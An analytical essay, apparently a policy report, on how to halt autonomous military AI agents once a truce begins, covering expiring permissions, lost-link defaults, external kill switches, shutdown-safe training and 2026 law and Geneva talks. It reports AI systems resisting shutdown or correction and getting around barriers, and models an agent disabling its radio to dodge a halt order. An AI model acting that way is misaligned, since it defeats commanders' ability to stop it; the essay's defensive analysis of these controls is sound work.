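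The limit of 40 assumes that agents attack at their usual pace, but an agent that expects a truce might speed up. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget" that would help. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 according to how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause for human approval once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. If each permission covered two hours or one attack, whichever came first, 40 agents could launch no more than 40 attacks. Sahoo has not tested the idea, and the scores would need care because someone has to assign them before the truce, when a strike on a launcher is still routine.

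The scheme fails if the officer who renews the permissions hasn't heard about the truce. Suppose a brigade headquarters renews them and the news takes six hours to reach it. The agents launch 120 attacks in that time. If the brigade then stops renewing, the agents launch about 20 more before their permissions run out, which is worse than if the brigade had sent an order to stop when the news arrived.

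Relays should therefore be able to pass on permissions but not create them. Requiring each permission to carry a digital signature from the level that first learns of a truce would enforce this. Subagents need the same restriction, and a subagent's permissions should never outlast those of the agent that started it. With two-hour permissions, the 120 subagents in the earlier example would launch about 60 attacks instead of 360.

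But requiring headquarters to renew permissions makes it a more valuable target. If Iran's decentralised units had needed fresh permission from Tehran every two hours, the American attacks on its command centres in 2026 might have disarmed many of them. A government that expects such attacks is unlikely to accept permissions that expire quickly for its air defences.

Agents that are out of contact for more than two hours have a similar problem. A drone that flies for three hours through jamming would lose its permission an hour before it reached the target. Longer permissions solve this, but they allow more attacks after a truce if no order gets through:

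| Length of permission | Average overrun | Maximum overrun | Renewals per day for 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 10 | 1,920 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 40 | 480 |
| 6 hours | 60 | 120 | 160 |
| 24 hours | 240 | 480 | 40 |

A force could mix short and long permissions, but even a few long ones can add many attacks to the overrun. If 35 agents had two-hour permissions and five had 24-hour ones, the overrun would average about 48 attacks, and the five agents with 24-hour permissions would cause 30 of them.

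The last column shows another danger. At 480 renewals a day, an officer has to decide on one every three minutes, and would probably approve them without checking. Automatic renewal would be worse, because the software would keep extending the agent's authority after a truce unless someone had connected it to news of the truce.

### The hour allowed to a drifting mine

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is a precedent for requiring weapons to expire. It forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

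A mine is closer to an autonomous weapon than it may seem. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, who calls the anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Nobody in 1907 could have recalled a drifting mine, but the convention made recall unnecessary because its one-hour limit began when control of the mine ended, without anyone having to send a message.

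This precedent is limited because navies lost little by accepting the one-hour rule. A mine that has drifted out of position is of little use to them. For anchored mines still in place, the parties promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, and to remove them after the war. An agent that hunts for rocket launchers while out of contact is still doing its job, so armed forces have more reason to resist a strict limit on it.

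A later treaty, the 1996 protocol on mines, set a standard for the mechanism's reliability. At least 90 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and, with a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Agents would need a similar standard. If the expiry mechanism failed in four of the 40 agents and those four carried on for a day, they would launch 48 attacks, more than twice the whole fleet's average overrun when every permission expires properly.

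### When the link fails

An agent can lose contact long before its permission expires. Its designers have to decide whether it then holds its position, returns or continues.

| Default | What an armed drone does | Main weakness | If a truce has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles without attacking | It runs out of fuel | It doesn't attack, but may alarm the enemy below |
| Return | Flies home by a set route | It has to navigate without a link, perhaps without satellite signals | It leaves, if the route avoids enemy positions |
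| Continue | Carries on with its task | Nobody can change its orders | It attacks until it runs out of targets, fuel or authority |

Sahoo suggests a rule between these defaults. An agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until it restores contact, so a drone could keep watching a road but couldn't bomb it. The drones in his scenario check in every 15 minutes. If 40 agents followed this rule and all lost contact, they would launch at most about five attacks before they had to stop.

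The obvious objection is that if every agent returned to base when it lost contact, an enemy could protect a whole town by jamming the agents' communications with a transmitter.

Part of the answer is to restrict which targets an agent may attack when it's out of contact. If its link were jammed, a drone could still strike a bridge that an officer had approved, until the approval expired, but it couldn't choose a new target. A truce could still begin while the drone was on its way, but the command would know what the drone might hit and until when.

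The default could also depend on how likely a truce is. If the enemy jams the link on most days, lost contact is weak evidence of a truce, so the agent has to rely on what its commanders knew at launch. The 10 per cent threshold from the earlier calculation can be used here. Commanders might put the chance of a truce during a flight at 2 per cent in an ordinary week and let the drone continue, but at 50 per cent on the last night of negotiations, when the drone should turn back.

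The United States applied a strict version of the return rule to its nuclear bombers from the late 1950s. On an alert, crews flew towards their targets but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on. Jamming could have stopped an attack, but the Air Force accepted that risk because starting a nuclear war by mistake would have been far worse. The stakes are lower with a small battlefield drone, and they don't justify letting jamming stop its attacks every day.

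Negotiators could also agree that both sides will stop jamming certain frequencies shortly before the truce and broadcast the halt order on them. Both governments have reason to do this if they want the truce to hold. The broadcast wouldn't reach a drone with no receiver, for which the only safe limit is the length of its flight.

### Stopping an agent from outside

An expiry date is of little use if the agent decides whether its permission is still valid, because it may have forgotten the date or may interpret the permission in a way that lets it continue. The check therefore belongs outside the model. A drone's bomb release could stay locked without a valid signed permission. When permission expires, a cyber agent could lose its login credentials, and a planning agent could lose access to the tool that assigns drones to targets.

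Sahoo's framework ties an agent's authority to a score for how well humans control it. The score is the lowest of six measures. When it falls below 0.4, software outside the agent restricts its tools, and below 0.2 the agent has to follow a predefined safe routine. But a truce doesn't lower any of the six measures. An agent that understands its original orders, reports on time and responds well to corrections would still have its weapons after the truce began, so a halt order needs a separate mechanism to remove access to them.

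The clearest recent example of an AI system being stopped from outside is a civilian one. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models, and the withdrawal didn't depend on how the models would have responded. Restoring access took longer than withdrawing it. Perez writes that Anthropic restored it in stages, and that one of the two models, Fable 5, returned worldwide on 1 July after the company had trained a filter to block a known way around its safeguards. A force that cuts off its agents for a three-day truce needs to decide beforehand who can turn them back on and what that person must check first.

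In Perez's survey of AI incidents, systems lacked an off switch much more often than they resisted being stopped. He counted 35 incidents in which someone could have stopped an agentic system if they had had the technical means or legal power. The technical means was missing in 30 of these, involving 15 vehicle incidents, eight with robots, six with software agents and one with another kind of system. Only two of all 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. Incident reports miss many cases, and Perez considers his classification of each system's autonomy the least reliable part of the data. The figures still suggest that buyers should first make sure an off switch exists.

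Whether such a switch can work depends on where the model runs. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's Pentagon contract by arguing that it allows only cloud use, which keeps the models from being integrated directly into weapons. A model in the cloud is easier to cut off than one on a drone, but it could still direct a drone over a radio link. Hiebert also quotes a January 2026 memo in which the Pentagon foresees agents for "kill chain execution". Cutting off the cloud model would stop new instructions to the drone, but not a strike that the drone could already complete on its own.

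Withdrawing a credential also requires a working link to whatever checks it. Withdrawal therefore works best with permissions that expire quickly, because a weapon that is out of contact still loses its authority soon. An enemy who stole the means of withdrawal could disarm the force, so commanders might require two officers to approve it. They would also want to control withdrawal themselves. The Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over the limits a supplier may set, and is unlikely to let a supplier switch off its agents during a war.

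An agent may also find a way around a single barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Perez recommends a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. A military version would first remove the ability to release weapons, then the tools for assigning new strikes. It would remove navigation and communication last, because drones still have to get home and subagents still have to receive the order.

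### Putting the end of the mission into the objective

Outside controls are more reliable if the agent isn't trying to get around them. The simplest step is to make obeying a halt order part of the objective: "Destroy the launchers in the valley until this headquarters ends the mission. Stopping when told is part of the mission and comes before everything else in this order."

Some evidence suggests that giving a shutdown order explicit priority helps. In the shutdown experiment with maths problems, Grok 4 almost never resisted once the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. But an agent can still misread an order with this wording, or lose the wording during a long task.

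It's harder to build the same attitude into training, where the agent learns from scores. Suppose a completed mission earns 10 points and the agent expects a 70 per cent chance of completing it, so carrying on is worth 7 points on average. If a halted mission earns nothing, the agent has a reason to avoid the order to halt. If a halted mission also earns 10, the agent does better by getting itself halted, perhaps by sending its commander alarming reports. Only a score of 7 removes both incentives, and the right score changes as the mission goes on.

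*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a related problem, how to stop an agent from learning the wrong lesson from interruptions. In its example, a robot gets some reward for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and more for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a human switches the robot off and brings it in. This reduces the reward from its trips outside, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes outside brought in. A patrol drone could likewise learn to avoid the area where its commanders usually recall it.

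Whether interruptions change what an agent learns to do depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, judges each action by the best action that could follow it. Orseau and Armstrong show that it can therefore learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa, another standard method, judges an action by what actually happens next, including the interruption, but they show how to correct for this. These results apply to an agent that learns while people interrupt it, and don't establish what a language model will do when it reads that headquarters is about to end its mission.

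Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather destroy three launchers than two in a run that ends at 06:00, and nine rather than eight in a run that ends at noon. But it has no preference between stopping at 06:00 with three destroyed and stopping at noon with nine destroyed. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent will ignore how its actions change the chance that the run ends early.

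Suppose the agent could spend some time disabling its radio so that a halt order is less likely to arrive:

| Choice | Chance of a halt at 06:00 | Launchers destroyed if halted at 06:00 | Launchers destroyed if it runs to noon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the radio alone | 50% | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Disable the radio | 5% | 2 | 8 | 7.7 |

An agent that maximises the average number of launchers disables the radio. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes from runs of the same length, so it weighs three launchers against two in a short run and nine against eight in a long one. Disabling the radio lowers its total by one launcher in both cases, so it leaves the radio alone.

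This elegant solution fits mission termination better than a ceasefire. Termination ends the run, but during a ceasefire the agent may keep running until noon without attacking. The run is then as long as it would have been without the ceasefire, so the agent can still prefer the version with more strikes. To cover ceasefires, trainers would have to treat the end of the agent's authority to attack as the end of the run. An agent that won't use any resources to avoid a halt also has no reason to use any to make one possible, so it might not repair a broken receiver that it needs to get the order.

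The early experiments also used simple agents in small grid worlds. The trainers taught each agent to vary its run length by reducing the reward each time it repeated one. A language model with a strike plan is much more complex than those agents, and a force couldn't rely on this training alone.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires tests to establish that a system completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A system that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The operators' controls must also come with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

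These rules cover part of the problem, but they set no maximum number of hours and don't require that a weapon can be recalled after launch. A commander's intentions also change when a truce begins, and a weapon without a communications link can act only on the earlier ones. The original 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when their link failed, but this didn't apply to weapons that the Pentagon had approved as fully autonomous.

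The 2023 version also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. It therefore wouldn't cover the agents that Army Cyber Command uses, and it probably wouldn't cover an agent that only plans strikes. Tan (July 2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. The 2023 wording may therefore change, and it's worth checking for a revision before relying on it.

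### Forty sets of AI rules

Civilian law offers little more. Perez surveyed 40 laws, technical standards and company policies and found seven with binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others mostly allow a service, or someone's right to use it, to be suspended.

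Vietnam's law assigns the responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension when necessary. In Korea, the head of any central agency can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Under the EU's AI Act, only the company or body that uses a high-risk system and the people it assigns to oversee it can press the stop button, so no public authority can do so.

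The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could buy a drone agent with no stop button without breaching the Act. None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey is military, partly because he left out rules for activities that existed before AI. The survey therefore doesn't show that armed forces have no stopping rules of their own.

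The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would move American law in the same direction. It would require large developers to be able to stop their models, cut off access and shut systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Congress hasn't passed it. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September recommends audits and internal controls, but contains nothing about halting a system.

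### The Geneva talks of 2026

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts spent three years writing possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came close to several of the remedies above. Under the draft, states should limit where and for how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes by itself. They should also ensure that it can be "deactivated in a timely manner", that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

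Because the draft said "and/or", a drone with no antenna would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour, although nobody could call it back before then. So even this draft didn't require that people be able to recall a deployed weapon, and its measures were only recommendations because it said "should".

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists three later drafts before the final report, which the group adopted by consensus at the beginning of September. Published accounts don't make clear whether the deactivation clause survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability and traceability. It does not list deactivation among the losses. In the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting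 Parties*, the group's chair says the result includes human judgement and control and "a broad range of risk mitigation measures".

If the clause did survive, it created no obligation. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the document as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement. France said the text "is not a treaty", according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control of a weapon. Türkiye also held that the text allowed autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a drone launched at 05:30 on approved terms could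 still be acting within the text at 06:20, even after a truce had begun.

The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. States didn't agree to negotiate a binding treaty, and the International Committee of the Red Cross said they had missed an opportunity. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule.

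Neither the September text nor the November decision requires a state to be able to recall a deployed weapon. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing law still applies to autonomous weapons. A state whose agent attacks after an agreed armistice has begun can be responsible for the violation even if it had no way to stop the agent. But under existing law, each state decides how to avoid such a violation.

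The experts could close much of the gap by changing "and/or" to "and", which would require a weapon to have both a way for people to deactivate it and a limit on how long it works without them. Armies that fly drones without antennas to avoid jamming would then have to add receivers or stop using those drones. Ukrainian officials say Russia already flies such drones, and Russia can block the change.
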